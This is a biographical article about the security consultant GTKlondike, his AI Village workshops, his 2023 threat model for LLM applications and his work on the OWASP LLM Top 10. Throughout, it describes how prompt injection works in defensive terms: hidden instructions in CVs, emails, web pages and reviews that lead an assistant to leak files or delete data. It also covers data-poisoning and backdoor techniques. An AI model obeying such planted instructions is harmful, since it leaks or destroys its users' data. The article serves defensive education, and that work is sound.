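# Gavin Klondike (GTKlondike): security consultant, AI Village organizer and educator

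## Career, teaching and the AI Village in biographies and conference programmes

Gavin Klondike, who also speaks and writes as GTKlondike, is a security consultant and teacher. He runs NetSec Explained, a blog and YouTube channel about network security, and has taught workshops and organized events for the AI Village, a volunteer group at the DEF CON hacker convention. Outside the AI Village, he is known mostly for his work on large language models. In 2023 he published a threat model for software built on them. His biographies say he contributed to the list of LLM risks from OWASP, a nonprofit whose lists of software weaknesses many companies use. In 2025 he gave talks on AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a mailbox or a database.

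His day job is in an older field, penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The client and tester first agree on what the tester may attack. The tester then tries to break in much as a criminal would, and gives the client a report describing each weakness and how to fix it. A "red team" does a broader version of this work, imitating a real adversary from start to finish, often without warning the defenders.

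A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text. It produces an answer by predicting a likely next piece of text, adding it to the text so far and repeating the step. GTKlondike explained this in *ChatGPT*, his notes to a 2023 talk, with an unfinished sentence about a cat that sat on something. Likely endings include "mat", "bed", "keyboard" and "clean clothes pile". An LLM application is the system around such a model, including its users, tools and data stores.

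Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It works because the model receives its instructions and the data it is processing as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. In direct injection, the attacker types the text, as when a customer tells an airline's chatbot to forget its rules and approve a refund. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in something the LLM will read later. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a CV, in white text on a white page, telling any LLM to rank this candidate first. A recruiter who uses an LLM to compare applicants would not see it. Attackers have since found less obvious hiding places, and in August 2026 researchers at the AI Village presented injections that arrived through monitoring data, phone calls, Slack messages and product descriptions.

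### DEF CON and the AI Village

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes DEF CON as a well-established hacker convention focused on computer security. It takes place in Las Vegas every August and draws tens of thousands of people, by its own account. Much of the activity happens in "villages", which are communities with a shared speciality. The convention gives villages rooms, but they run their own programmes and choose their own speakers, so "spoke at DEF CON" can refer to a talk on the main stage or in a village's room.

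Sven Cattell, a mathematician who had moved into malware detection, founded the AI Village in 2018. Its members are hackers and data scientists, and its stated purpose is to educate people about the use and abuse of artificial intelligence in security and privacy. Security Boulevard's *Highlights of AI Village DefCon China 2018* (2018) reported on the group's discussions of machine learning in attack and defence at DEF CON China in May of that year.

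Competitions are a large part of what the village does. In a "capture the flag" contest, the organizers set puzzles that contestants can solve only by breaking something, and each solution yields a "flag" worth points. NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition* describes a month-long contest that the village ran with the company's red team at DEF CON 30 in 2022. It had 22 challenges and drew more than 3,000 people from over 70 countries. Some challenges required contestants to work out whether a particular record had been in a model's training data, and others required them to corrupt the training data. Nobody solved the challenge called Crop2 until the organizers gave hints that narrowed a search space of more than 800 billion combinations.

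### From network security to machine learning

The fullest public description of Klondike's working life is a one-paragraph biography published in 2021 by CactusCon, a hacker conference in Arizona. It describes him as a senior consultant and researcher with a passion for network security, "both attack and defense". It mentions his articles in industry magazines, his talks at DEF CON, DEF CON China and CactusCon, and NetSec Explained, which covers intermediate and advanced topics "in an easy to understand way". According to the biography, he was then working on ways to ease the shortage of skilled security staff by using machine learning to extend what existing analysts can do.

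AI Village's *DEFCON 30 Friday Schedule* (2022) repeats the paragraph word for word. An undated notice from the Phoenix Linux users' group for a talk called *Machine Learning for Security Analysts* does too, but omits DEF CON China. Speakers usually supply their own biographies and organizers rarely check them. The matching text makes it very likely that this happened here, so the three publications count as one source, Klondike himself. His account is good enough evidence of a job title or a conference appearance, since a false claim would be easy to expose, but much weaker evidence of influence. For example, the biography mentions magazine articles without giving their titles or naming the magazines.

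Employers in security have complained for years that they cannot find enough trained people. Rather than training more, Klondike's stated research aim was to make existing analysts more productive by having software take over some of the sorting and searching that fills their day. This aim explains much of what he later taught. The biographies mention no paper, tool or measurement from this research, and the word "currently" precedes it in both 2021 and 2022, so it is best read as a statement of direction.

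Dates before 2020 are hard to establish. The biographies give no founding year for NetSec Explained, though the channel existed by the time of the Phoenix notice. That notice probably predates the CactusCon one, since its list of conferences is shorter and its abstract lacks a sentence about Python that later versions include, but Klondike may have sent an old biography to a small local meeting. His biography also does not specify which DEF CON China he attended. The AI Village had its own two-day programme at the May 2018 event in Beijing, and Cloudflare's *Technology's Promise* describes another event at the end of May 2019. He does not appear in the AI Village's programme for the Las Vegas convention of August 2019, so if he spoke at DEF CON in Las Vegas before 2020, he did so in another year or elsewhere at the convention.

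Klondike's earliest talk with a firm date is "Hacking with Skynet: How AI Is Empowering Adversaries". The AI Village scheduled it under his handle for a 50-minute slot on 7 August 2020, at that year's online DEF CON. Handelman (2020) shared the recording on a security blog that October, in *DEF CON 28 Safe Mode AI Village*, and named GTKlondike as the speaker. Klondike also gave the talk at CactusCon in 2021.

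According to the abstract, preserved on TIB AV-Portal's *AI Village* page, automation had so far helped defenders by finding new threats, speeding up discovery and freeing staff for other work. Klondike then argued that attackers could use AI too, and that the machine-learning systems defenders were installing had weaknesses of their own, which gave attackers new targets. The second claim matters for his later career because he was already treating the AI component as part of the system a tester should attack, more than two years before ChatGPT, and his 2023 threat model applies the same idea to LLMs.

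### The workshop "Machine Learning for Security Analysts"

The class Klondike taught most often was taught from the defender's perspective. He opened its abstract by saying that "over a quarter" of the products security teams use to detect attacks contained machine learning, but that it was "nothing more than a mysterious buzzword" to many of the analysts who watch for alerts and decide which are real attacks. Analysts who do not understand machine learning cannot easily tell a badly configured product from one that is working as designed.

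The statistic is doubtful. It has no source, and the sentence begins with "Today" in the Phoenix notice, at CactusCon in 2021 and still in January 2023, although the share of such products is unlikely to have stayed the same. The argument holds well enough even if only a modest share of detection tools rely on machine learning, because the people who run them need some idea of how they produce their results.

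Klondike's remedy was to have analysts build such tools themselves, following what he called the seven-step machine learning process. His abstracts do not list the steps, but a common version in beginners' courses runs as follows, with a spam filter as the example:

1. Collect data: several thousand old emails.
2. Prepare it: label each email as spam or legitimate, and break the text into words.
3. Choose a type of model.
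4. Train the model on most of the emails.
5. Evaluate it on the emails kept back, which it has not seen.
6. Adjust its settings and repeat.
7. Use it on new mail.

NetsecExplained's *Machine Learning for Security Analysts*, a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, links to workbooks for a spam filter and for a program that predicts whether a web address is malicious. One spam workbook uses scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. The workbooks run in a web browser through Google's Colab service, which explains the abstract's statement that participants had nothing to install. Some experience with Python was strongly encouraged.

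The classic method for a first spam filter is naive Bayes, which a student can build from scratch with little more than counting and multiplication. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a training set contains 100 emails, of which 40 are spam and 60 are legitimate, and three words turn up in them as follows:

| Word | Spam emails containing it (of 40) | Legitimate emails containing it (of 60) |
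|---|---|---|
| free | 20 | 3 |
| invoice | 4 | 18 |
| meeting | 2 | 15 |

A new email contains the word "free". The filter scores each category by multiplying the category's share of all mail by the share of its emails that contain the word. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for spam and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for legitimate mail. The probability that the email is spam is the spam score divided by the sum of the two scores, 0.20 / 0.23, or about 87%.

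If the email also contains "invoice", each score gets one more factor:

spam: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.020

legitimate: 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.009

The probability of spam falls to 0.020 / 0.029, about 69%. (The calculation leaves out words that are absent from the email, which some versions of the method also count.)

The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence once the category is fixed. But words like "bank" and "account" tend to appear together, so the filter counts nearly the same clue twice and produces probabilities that are too extreme, though it often still picks the right category. Another problem is that if a word has never appeared in a legitimate email, its share is zero, which makes the whole legitimate score zero, whatever else the email contains. The usual fix is to pretend that each category has one extra email with the word and one without, so that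 0 out of 60 becomes 1 out of 62.

The same small model shows what Klondike meant by new attack surfaces in the Skynet talk. Suppose a spammer who suspects how the filter works adds the harmless word "meeting". The spam score becomes 0.020 × 0.05 = 0.001 and the legitimate score becomes 0.009 × 0.25 = 0.00225, so the probability of spam drops to about 31%. A filter that blocks everything above 50% lets the message through, even though the advertisement has not changed. An analyst who has built such a filter by hand is probably more likely to anticipate this than one who has only read the vendor's brochure.

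At DEF CON 29 in August 2021, Klondike taught a 90-minute "Intro to ML Workshop" in the AI Village on each of the three mornings, and no other named speaker had as many slots there that year. The village gave him two more 90-minute sessions in 2022, on the Friday and the Sunday, titled "Automate Detection with Machine Learning" but with the same abstract. *Machine Learning for Security Analysts*, an entry in the security conference database InfoconDB, records a two-hour version at CactusCon 11 on 28 January 2023. Organizers who invite someone back year after year are presumably satisfied with him, and that counts for more than anything in a biography. The programmes don't show how many people came or whether they ran their detection products any better afterwards.

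### ChatGPT as a tester's assistant

By the summer of 2023 his subject had shifted to LLMs. e-Discovery Team's *VEGAS BABY! The AI Village at DEFCON Sponsors Red Team Hacking* (2023) dates DEF CON 31 to 10–13 August. AI Village's *DEFCON 31* programme lists a 55-minute slot for Klondike on the Saturday afternoon, titled "ChatGPT: Your Red Teaming Ally". His published notes cover help for both red teams and defenders. For defenders, they cover gathering details of known attacks, finding flaws in code and writing search queries for logs.

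Klondike began with warnings. He said that because ChatGPT is a cloud service, testers must never paste in a client's name, code or network addresses, and should use stand-ins such as "ACME Corp". Its code can contain bugs, so they should treat the output as inspiration and rewrite it. He also worried about the embarrassment if a client ran a report through a detector and found that a machine had written it. This worry is a small piece of evidence about his day job, and more natural than anything in the biographies, since it would probably occur only to someone who writes reports for clients. Finally, he warned against handing over one's thinking to a tool that is "known to be confidently wrong at times".

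In the notes, Klondike called ChatGPT's ability to reason "non-existent" and advised users to have it work through problems step by step, which made its answers more accurate. The advice was sound for its time, but his assessment describes the ChatGPT of 2023. Since 2024, AI companies have trained models specifically to reason through problems before they answer.

The talk fits his old aim of helping existing staff do more. He suggests, among other things, having ChatGPT play a senior analyst who mentors a junior, but the junior is the person least able to notice when ChatGPT is confidently wrong. An experienced tester can save an hour by using a script from ChatGPT and checking it at a glance, but a beginner may not catch its mistakes before handing it in. By Klondike's own account of the tool, most of the benefit in 2023 would have gone to people who already had the skills, so it would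 have done more to relieve a staff shortage than a lack of skills.

NetSec Explained has also compiled "Attacking-and-Defending-Generative-AI", a reading list of links on attacks against generative AI and defences against them. Unlike the earlier workshop, it has no exercises. Starlog's *Inside the LLM Security Arsenal*, an entry in a software directory, points readers to the list.

### His role at the AI Village

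Klondike taught at the village and helped run it. InfoconDB's entry for January 2023 lists him as "AI Village organizer", and the notes to his talk that August give a contact address at the village's domain. Such an address is somewhat better evidence than a biography, because the village has to issue it. His speaker profile for RSA Conference, a large security trade conference where he had a session in 2024, gives the more specific title of Head of Workshops and Demos.

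The 2023 programme suggests what such a post might involve. The village planned two demonstration stations, each with a pair of powerful graphics cards, and a third for remote demos. Visitors could try open AI systems such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, and anyone with an open-source demo of interest to the security community could apply to show it. The year before, the village had shown the image generator Stable Diffusion a few days before its release. There was also a beginners' exercise called Prompt Detective, where participants practised prompt injection on LLMs the village had set up as targets. The programme does not credit any of this to a particular organizer, so Klondike's part in it is a guess based on his title.

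His current role at AI Village is unclear. The group's *Leadership Team* page listed four people in April 2026 and eleven by August. He was not on either list, and nobody on the August list held the title of Head of Workshops and Demos. This does not establish whether or when he left. Neither version of the page lists former members or dates of service, and the four-person list must have omitted many of the volunteers who run an event this size.

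Conference programmes do not settle the matter either. The AI Village's schedule for DEF CON 32 in 2024 lists most sessions without a speaker, so the absence of Klondike's name means very little. The programme for August 2026 names its several dozen speakers, and he is not among them, so it is fairly safe to conclude that he had no billed session in the village that year. He may still have been there as a volunteer or a visitor. He was still speaking publicly in 2025, when he gave his talks on AI agents.

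## The 2023 threat model for LLM applications

Klondike's fullest written account of LLM security is *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, an article he published as GTKlondike on the AI Village's website. A threat model lists a system's parts, what could go wrong at each, and what to do about it. His describes an imaginary application, and he offered it as a starting point for people building their own threat models.

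The article has no date, but Klondike writes that OWASP kicked off its project on LLM risks "this past week" and that he joined the kick-off. OWASP (2023) announced the project on 23 May and invited volunteers to a kick-off call on Wednesday 31 May. Klondike therefore probably published the article in the first week of June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT was released.

Klondike built the threat model to resolve a debate among the volunteers over which LLM behaviours are vulnerabilities and which are just features of how an LLM works. He defined a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger. Under this definition, one behaviour can be both a feature and a vulnerability. For example, an LLM that follows instructions wherever they appear in its input is working as built, but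 an attacker can exploit that behaviour.

### The diagram and its three boundaries

Klondike began, as threat modelers usually do, with a data flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and the data that moves between them. He chose level 0, the least detailed kind, and drew four elements:

- external prompt sources, such as users, web pages and the text of emails
- the LLM
- server-side functions, meaning code that the application runs at the LLM's request, such as a search tool
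- private data sources, such as internal documents and databases

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust. Klondike drew trust boundaries between the LLM and outside sources (TB01), server functions (TB02), and private data (TB03).

Klondike's main idea was to put boundaries on every side of the LLM. In The Application Security Podcast's *OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, recorded in August 2023, he said that many developers drew a single boundary, with the user on one side and the LLM, functions and data on the other. If a user gets the LLM to request something, the request then comes from inside the boundary, where nothing checks it. He suggested treating the LLM as "another user", like a personal assistant who should not see files that their employer may not see.

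TB01 applies in both directions because anyone who controls part of an LLM's input can control part of its output. Suppose an attacker gets the LLM to include browser code in its summary of a web page by planting text on that page. If the application inserts the summary into its own page unchanged, the reader's browser runs the code. This is cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites. The application can prevent it with the usual defence of converting special characters so that the browser displays the code as text.

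At TB02, the company's own servers are at risk. Klondike's example is `exec()`, a function that runs whatever text it receives as code. LangChain, a popular toolkit for LLM applications, had this kind of flaw in a component that answered maths questions by passing the LLM's output to a Python interpreter. A user could word a "question" so that the LLM produced commands for the server instead of arithmetic. NVIDIA's red team verified the flaw, listed as CVE-2023-29374 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and reported that LangChain had fixed the exploit by version 0.0.141.

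At TB03 the application has to decide who may see what, and Klondike insisted that it make this decision outside the LLM. An LLM cannot reliably tell from text whether "I am the finance director" is true. On the podcast he recalled a company that wanted to train a model on all its customers' information and still prevent customer A from seeing customer B's. He told them it could not be done. The workable design keeps the records in a database, has each customer log in, and passes the LLM only what that customer may read. When A is logged in, the LLM never receives B's records, so it cannot reveal them however A words the request.

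The article is less clear about this than the podcast. It advises treating access from the LLM "as though it were a typical user", and a developer might respond by giving the LLM its own account with permission to read every customer's records. The database would then accept the account and return customer B's records to customer A. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. As Klondike said on the podcast, the database has to check the permissions of the person asking.

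### Assumptions and STRIDE

Klondike next listed his assumptions. The model is private or fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use). The surrounding software follows OWASP's standard advice for web applications and checks who may use the LLM, but nothing checks or filters what passes between the LLM and the internal functions and data. The company stores conversations to fix and improve future models. Outsiders may get unrestricted access to the LLM's programming interface, which he said was already happening. Any email or web page counts as an outside source, even if the application's code fetched it.

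He looked for threats using STRIDE, a checklist that security teams have relied on for over 25 years. Its name comes from the initials of its six categories. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from his article.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example in an LLM application |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Uses someone else's credentials | Logs in to a company chatbot with a stolen password |
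| Tampering | Alters stored data or data in transit | Edits a document that the LLM will look up |
| Repudiation | Acts in a way nobody can trace back | Deletes files through the LLM, so the log shows only the LLM's account |
| Information disclosure | Reads something without permission | Gets another customer's address from the chatbot |
| Denial of service | Stops legitimate users from using the system | Floods the LLM with requests for long essays |
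| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers they should not have | Has the LLM run a function reserved for administrators |

Klondike went through the checklist at each boundary. He normally fills in three tables per boundary, one for the element on each side and one for the channel between them, but he used two here because the threat model was only an outline. For each STRIDE category, he listed strengths that would prevent an attack and weaknesses that would allow one.

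### The seven vulnerabilities

This produced seven vulnerabilities, one of which appears at two boundaries.

| Code | Boundary | Weakness | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VULN01 | TB01 | Prompt injection: users can override the developer's instructions | Keep confidential data out of training, distrust all output, and restrict the data and actions the LLM can request |
| VULN02 | TB01 | Users can change the model's settings | Expose as little of the programming interface as possible and filter outside input |
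| VULN03 | TB01 | Users enter private information into a third party's LLM | Warn them at sign-up and whenever they connect |
| VULN04 | TB01 | The LLM cannot keep information secret | Do not train it on data that some users should not see, and put access controls on the data sources |
| VULN05 | TB02, TB03 | Whoever controls the prompt can control the output | Restrict the output before any function uses it |
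| VULN06 | TB02 | Output from server functions goes straight back into the LLM | Filter it, and remove sensitive information before showing it to users or training on it |
| VULN07 | TB03 | The LLM has no concept of who may see private data | Require ordinary login and permission checks before access |

Klondike's advice on prompt injection opens with "Not a lot we can do directly", and the rest is about limiting the damage. His assessment has held up well. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a guide to threats from LLMs by a leading specialist in threat modeling, still calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable".

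The advice on VULN03 is the weakest. People soon learn to dismiss a warning that appears at every connection, and it won't stop an employee who has decided that pasting in a client's contract is worth the risk.

VULN06's title describes output returning from a function to the LLM, but its explanation describes input going from the LLM to the function. Both deserve attention. For example, an attacker could make the LLM use a web-fetching function to request a page on an internal server that outsiders cannot reach. Checking the address before fetching would stop this, as would filtering the page before the LLM repeats its contents to the attacker.

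### A hidden instruction in an email

Suppose an LLM-based office assistant can read its user's mailbox, search company files and send email. A stranger sends the user a message containing hidden instructions for any AI reading it to find a confidential contract and send it to an outside address. The user then asks for a summary of the morning's mail.

The message first crosses TB01 and enters the prompt alongside the user's request. A developer could easily miss this crossing because a mailbox that only the user can read looks like private data, even though anyone can send messages to it. A filter may catch a crude instruction here, but no control will catch every instruction, so the developer should assume that the LLM will sometimes follow one.

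The LLM then requests the contract across TB03, and the file store returns it only if the user has permission to open it. A user who works on that contract every day has permission, so the text goes to the LLM.

To send the contract, the LLM has to call the email function across TB02. The application can block this by withholding that function during summaries, by allowing only recipients inside the company, or by asking the user to approve each message. Klondike described a similar attack on the podcast, in which a hidden instruction on a web page could make ChatGPT delete a user's emails through Zapier, a service that connects it to other programs. Zapier responded by adding a confirmation button.

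If the application blocks the email, the contract can still leak through the summary, which crosses TB01 on its way back to the user. The hidden text might include an instruction to add an image whose web address contains passages from the contract. When the application loads the image, it sends that address to the attacker's server. The application can prevent this by refusing to load images from unknown sites.

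The hidden text could still get past all of these controls by telling the LLM to describe a fraudulent invoice as routine. The LLM would open no forbidden file and call no function, and its summary would be false but otherwise harmless plain text. Klondike's advice to distrust all output still applies, but only the user can follow it, by opening the invoice.

Two years later, in June 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieve a company's internal files and send them to an outside server, according to ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics*. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft closed that path within days and reported that no customers were affected. Copilot works with its user's permissions, so a permission check on the files would not have helped, and the defence had to be applied at the point where data left the system.

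### How much support the model has

Klondike presents the threat model as his own opinion, with input from experts at the AI Village. He reports no experiment, so the article doesn't show that an application built to his recommendations would resist attack. The Copilot case suggests only that he looked for vulnerabilities in the right places.

Harang (2024) took a similar view in *Practical LLM Security*, telling the Black Hat security conference that an LLM should always sit inside its own security boundary. NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* goes further and has testers treat the model itself as a possible attacker. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source code audit, supports checking both input and output, because a rule that cleans text entering the prompt does nothing about dangerous text coming out, and vice versa.

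Later threat models are more detailed. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) draws eight trust boundaries for a healthcare system, including one for logged data. Klondike assumed that the company stores conversations, but his diagram omits the store, which may hold more private information than any other part of the application. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) gives each threat a severity score. Klondike did not rank his seven threats, so a team using his model would have to decide which to address first.

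Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, did some of the testing that Klondike had not. Like Klondike, they used STRIDE, mainly on the custom versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI calls GPTs. They identified 26 possible lines of attack and confirmed 19 of them, partly or fully, in real-world settings. This is good evidence that the danger is real, but it doesn't show how well Klondike's defences work.

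A year after publishing the model, Klondike explained it on the Threat Modeling Podcast. The 51-minute episode, *Threat modeling for large language model applications* (2 August 2024), also covers a case study from his experience. The episode page links to the original article, so he had probably not replaced it with a newer version.

### What Klondike left out

Klondike ignored denial of service "for this exercise" and gave no reason, though he thought it mattered. On the podcast that August, he explained that an attacker can type one sentence asking for a five-paragraph essay, repeat the request rapidly, and tie up the expensive processors that other users need. Limiting the length of answers helps, but a user who can change the settings could raise the limit, which gives developers another reason to fix VULN02.

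He argued at more length for leaving hallucinations, or made-up answers, out of the threat model. An LLM produces likely text, which is sometimes false. He called this "not a bug, it's a feature" and told security staff to plan around it. He disliked the word "hallucination" because it describes a human experience, and preferred to say that LLMs "make things up".

Made-up answers are a product of an LLM's normal operation, but that alone doesn't justify leaving them off Klondike's list. Harang traced both made-up answers and prompt injection to the way LLMs generate text, and Klondike listed prompt injection first.

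A better reason for the exclusion is that a made-up answer usually involves no attacker. Steve Wilson, who started the OWASP project, described an exception on the same podcast. LLMs that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and they tend to invent the same names repeatedly, so attackers register those names and fill the packages with malicious code. This meets Klondike's definition of a vulnerability, since a threat source is exploiting a weakness. His model still covers the attack under VULN05, because a program that installs whatever the LLM recommends is using unchecked output. The omission matters more when a person acts on the answer. Shostack agrees with Klondike that true and false answers come from the same process, yet he lists hallucination as a threat and has developers ask what happens if there is more of it than they hoped.

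Klondike also excluded training-data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the data that a model learns from. His threat model covers an application whose LLM is already complete, so training is outside its scope. He also thought that poisoning required either an attacker with a developer's access to the data or developers who accept data directly from untrusted sources, as Microsoft did with Tay, a chatbot that learned abuse from its users in 2016. Before adding poisoning to the list, he wanted a recent entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities or a real case from outside academic research.

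The scope is reasonable for a company that rents a finished model, but it fits poorly with Klondike's own assumptions. His imaginary company has a private or fine-tuned model and stores conversations to improve future ones. If it trains on those conversations, it accepts data directly from users, which is how Tay went wrong.

Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems*, another STRIDE analysis, dates from the period when OWASP was drafting its first list. Unlike Klondike's analysis, it includes poisoning, and it calls tampering with well-known public training data "viable in practice", though it cites no incident. One entry in its table repeats the title of VULN06 almost word for word, so Sophos may well have read Klondike's article and still chosen to include poisoning.

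Shostack cites a more worrying result from October 2025, when a paper by Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to poison models across a wide range of sizes. This weakens the hope that a huge training set would dilute the poison. An attacker who had to control 0.01% of a billion-document training set would need 100,000 poisoned documents, but if 250 are enough whatever the set's size, one person could write them in a few weeks.

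Poisoning an existing model is cheap too. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that in a test, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model, which anyone can download, in about an hour for less than $100. Klondike's two conditions do not cover a company that downloads a poisoned model, because it has neither let an attacker into its systems nor accepted any training data. Wilson said on the 2023 podcast that attackers had already uploaded tampered models through stolen accounts, but he did not name a specific case.

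The incident closest to what Klondike asked for appears in AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), which describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding false information to AI. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can draw on web pages retrieved when the user asks a question, so the false story may never have entered any model's training data. If so, it would be untrusted text crossing TB01, in Klondike's terms.

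The evidence that poisoning is cheap and practical is now strong, but well-documented attacks on real products are still hard to find. Klondike's demand for a real case made sense for a short list in 2023, but it is a poor test for this kind of attack, because a careful attacker would make the model behave normally until a chosen phrase appears, and a company could use it for years without noticing. Developers should now include poisoning in their threat models, even if they never train a model themselves. As Shostack points out, they cannot change the data behind someone else's model, but they can consider it when choosing one.

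## The contribution to OWASP's list of LLM risks

The project that prompted Klondike's article produced the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of ten risks with examples and defences for each. According to his RSA Conference profile, he was the original author of the first two entries, LLM01 on prompt injection and LLM02 on insecure output handling. This is the biggest claim in any of his biographies, and it is hard to check because hundreds of people worked on the list.

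### How OWASP made the list

Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the software security company Contrast Security, started the list in the spring of 2023. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his later O'Reilly book, he recalled collecting research papers and summarizing them with ChatGPT. He then showed ChatGPT some entries from OWASP's list of web application risks and asked for a draft about LLMs in the same format. Wilson sent the result to his colleague Jeff Williams, who had written the first OWASP Top 10, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to propose it as a project, and OWASP approved it in May.

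In the project's second week, Wilson said in the Application Security Podcast episode *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs* that 170 people had joined the kick-off call and 260 were in the working group. He planned to finish in eight weeks. Companies were already rushing LLM features to market, and he thought the field would look entirely different in a year.

By October, when OWASP (2023) published version 1.1, the team had grown to nearly 500 experts, over 125 of them active contributors. The team had spent a month proposing threats and had written up 43. Members cut these to ten over several rounds of voting, and a sub-team then revised each entry and released it for public review. OWASP (2023) reported that every sub-team had at least 12 experts for the release candidate, version 0.9.

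The contributors sometimes disagreed about what belonged on the list. "Excessive agency", which means giving an LLM more power than it needs, was ranked eighth, though Wilson recalled that some contributors thought it was not a security problem at all and others thought it was the biggest one.

Before the list was finished, the US Department of Health and Human Services referred to version 0.5 in a July 2023 advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future of AI Security*.

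### Who wrote the first two entries

Klondike made a similar claim on The Application Security Podcast in August 2023, a few weeks after the release of version 1.0. He said he wrote numbers one and two "with a couple other people as well". Wilson, who was on the same episode and had just invited him to explain the second entry, did not object. This is better evidence than the profile, since few people would make a false claim in front of the person best placed to correct it. Klondike also claims less here than in the profile, because he credits co-authors.

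The published list is consistent with his account but does not prove it. OWASP names Klondike, for the AI Village, among nearly 100 contributors to version 1.1, but the LLM01 and LLM02 entries have no bylines. His threat model is one of twelve references in LLM01 and one of six in LLM02, but either he or another contributor who found it useful could have added those citations. Johann Rehberger, also a contributor, would have a stronger claim based on citations alone, because his blog Embrace The Red supplies three of the references in LLM01 and two in LLM02.

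Prompt injection was probably on the list before Klondike joined. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM*, Chopskie (2023) gives a list with prompt injection first and no entry for output handling. He calls it version 0.5, but it differs from the version 0.5 that OWASP (2023) published on 1 July. The published version still refers to "LLM03:2023 - Inadequate Sandboxing" and "LLM10:2023 - Training Data Poisoning", which match the third and tenth entries on Chopskie's list, so his list is almost certainly an earlier draft. Trend Micro (2023) dates the first draft to May, and the volunteers' kick-off call was on 31 May.

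Klondike has a better claim to have shaped LLM02, insecure output handling. The early list had separate entries for unauthorized code execution and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. Both can happen when an application trusts an LLM's output, and LLM02 covers this shared cause. On the podcast, Klondike recalled a lot of discussion about "the actual root of the problem". He thought it was the missing trust boundary between the LLM and the functions behind it, which is also the main idea of his threat model.

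People on this project used the word "wrote" loosely. Wilson said in June 2023 that he "wrote" the first list "just for fun", and only later explained how much of it came from ChatGPT. Most likely, Klondike wrote much of the first full draft of both entries that month, with a few others, and the sub-teams then revised it. He can fairly be called the "original author" of that draft, but not the author of the text that OWASP published.

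Wilson evidently valued Klondike's work, since the two gave a session together at RSA Conference in 2024. The Sessionize speaker profile *Steve Wilson* mentions a "Top Session" vote for Wilson's talk on generative AI security there. It does not name the talk or a co-speaker, but the talk was probably the session with Klondike.

### The text of LLM01 and LLM02

Klondike published his article about a month before version 0.5, and several of its ideas appear in that version's LLM01 and LLM02 entries. He had advised developers to treat access from the LLM like access from a typical user. OWASP told them to "Treat the LLM as an untrusted user" in LLM01 and "as any other user" in LLM02. "Untrusted" is an improvement, because companies trust some of their typical users with a great deal. LLM01 also called for trust boundaries between the LLM, outside sources and the functions it can use, which correspond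 to TB01 and TB02 in Klondike's diagram. LLM02 included his point that whoever controls the prompt can control the output. Version 1.1 kept all of this advice.

The sub-team rewrote much of LLM01 for version 0.9. They dropped filtering out malicious prompts, one of the defences in version 0.5, and acknowledged that there was no fully reliable way to prevent prompt injection within the LLM. This brought LLM01 closer to Klondike's view that developers could do little about injection directly. Most of the remaining defences limited the damage, for example by having the user approve each email before the application sends or deletes it.

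One of the new recommendations was risky. OWASP advised giving the LLM "its own API tokens" (credentials for using other software) and only as much access as it needs. In a chatbot that serves many customers, this could create the kind of "confused deputy" that the same entry warned about, as would giving the LLM its own database account.

LLM02, insecure output handling, changed less until version 1.1. OWASP had defined it as "a type of prompt injection vulnerability". In version 1.1, for which contributor Ads Dawson led work on the entries, OWASP redefined it as failing to check an LLM's output properly before passing it to other parts of the system. The new definition is better because an LLM can produce dangerous output without an attacker.

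Suppose a shop's managers can ask about sales in plain English, and an LLM turns each question into a database command. A customer posts a product review that contains an instruction to delete the table of orders. When a manager asks what buyers complained about last month, the LLM reads the review and writes a command to delete the table. The prompt injection has worked, but it has produced only text. The damage comes when the application runs the command without checking it, which is insecure output handling. The application could prevent this damage by using a database account that can read records but not change them. This would also protect the orders if the LLM misunderstood a manager who wanted to "clear" old orders from a report.

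Wilson made the same point more generally on the podcast. He said that many of the attacks seen so far might start with prompt injection but then have to exploit two or three other vulnerabilities before they do serious harm.

### Klondike's seven vulnerabilities and OWASP's ten

The table matches Klondike's vulnerabilities to the 2023 entries by content. Some of the matches are loose.

| Klondike's vulnerability | Closest entry in 2023 |
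|---|---|
| VULN01: users can override the developer's instructions | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| VULN02: users can change the model's settings | LLM04 Model Denial of Service, in part |
| VULN03: users enter private information into a third party's LLM | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure, in part |
| VULN04: the LLM cannot keep information secret | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| VULN05: whoever controls the prompt can control the output | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling |
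| VULN06: output from functions goes straight back into the LLM | LLM01 Prompt Injection and LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design |
| VULN07: the LLM has no concept of who may see private data | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure and LLM08 Excessive Agency |

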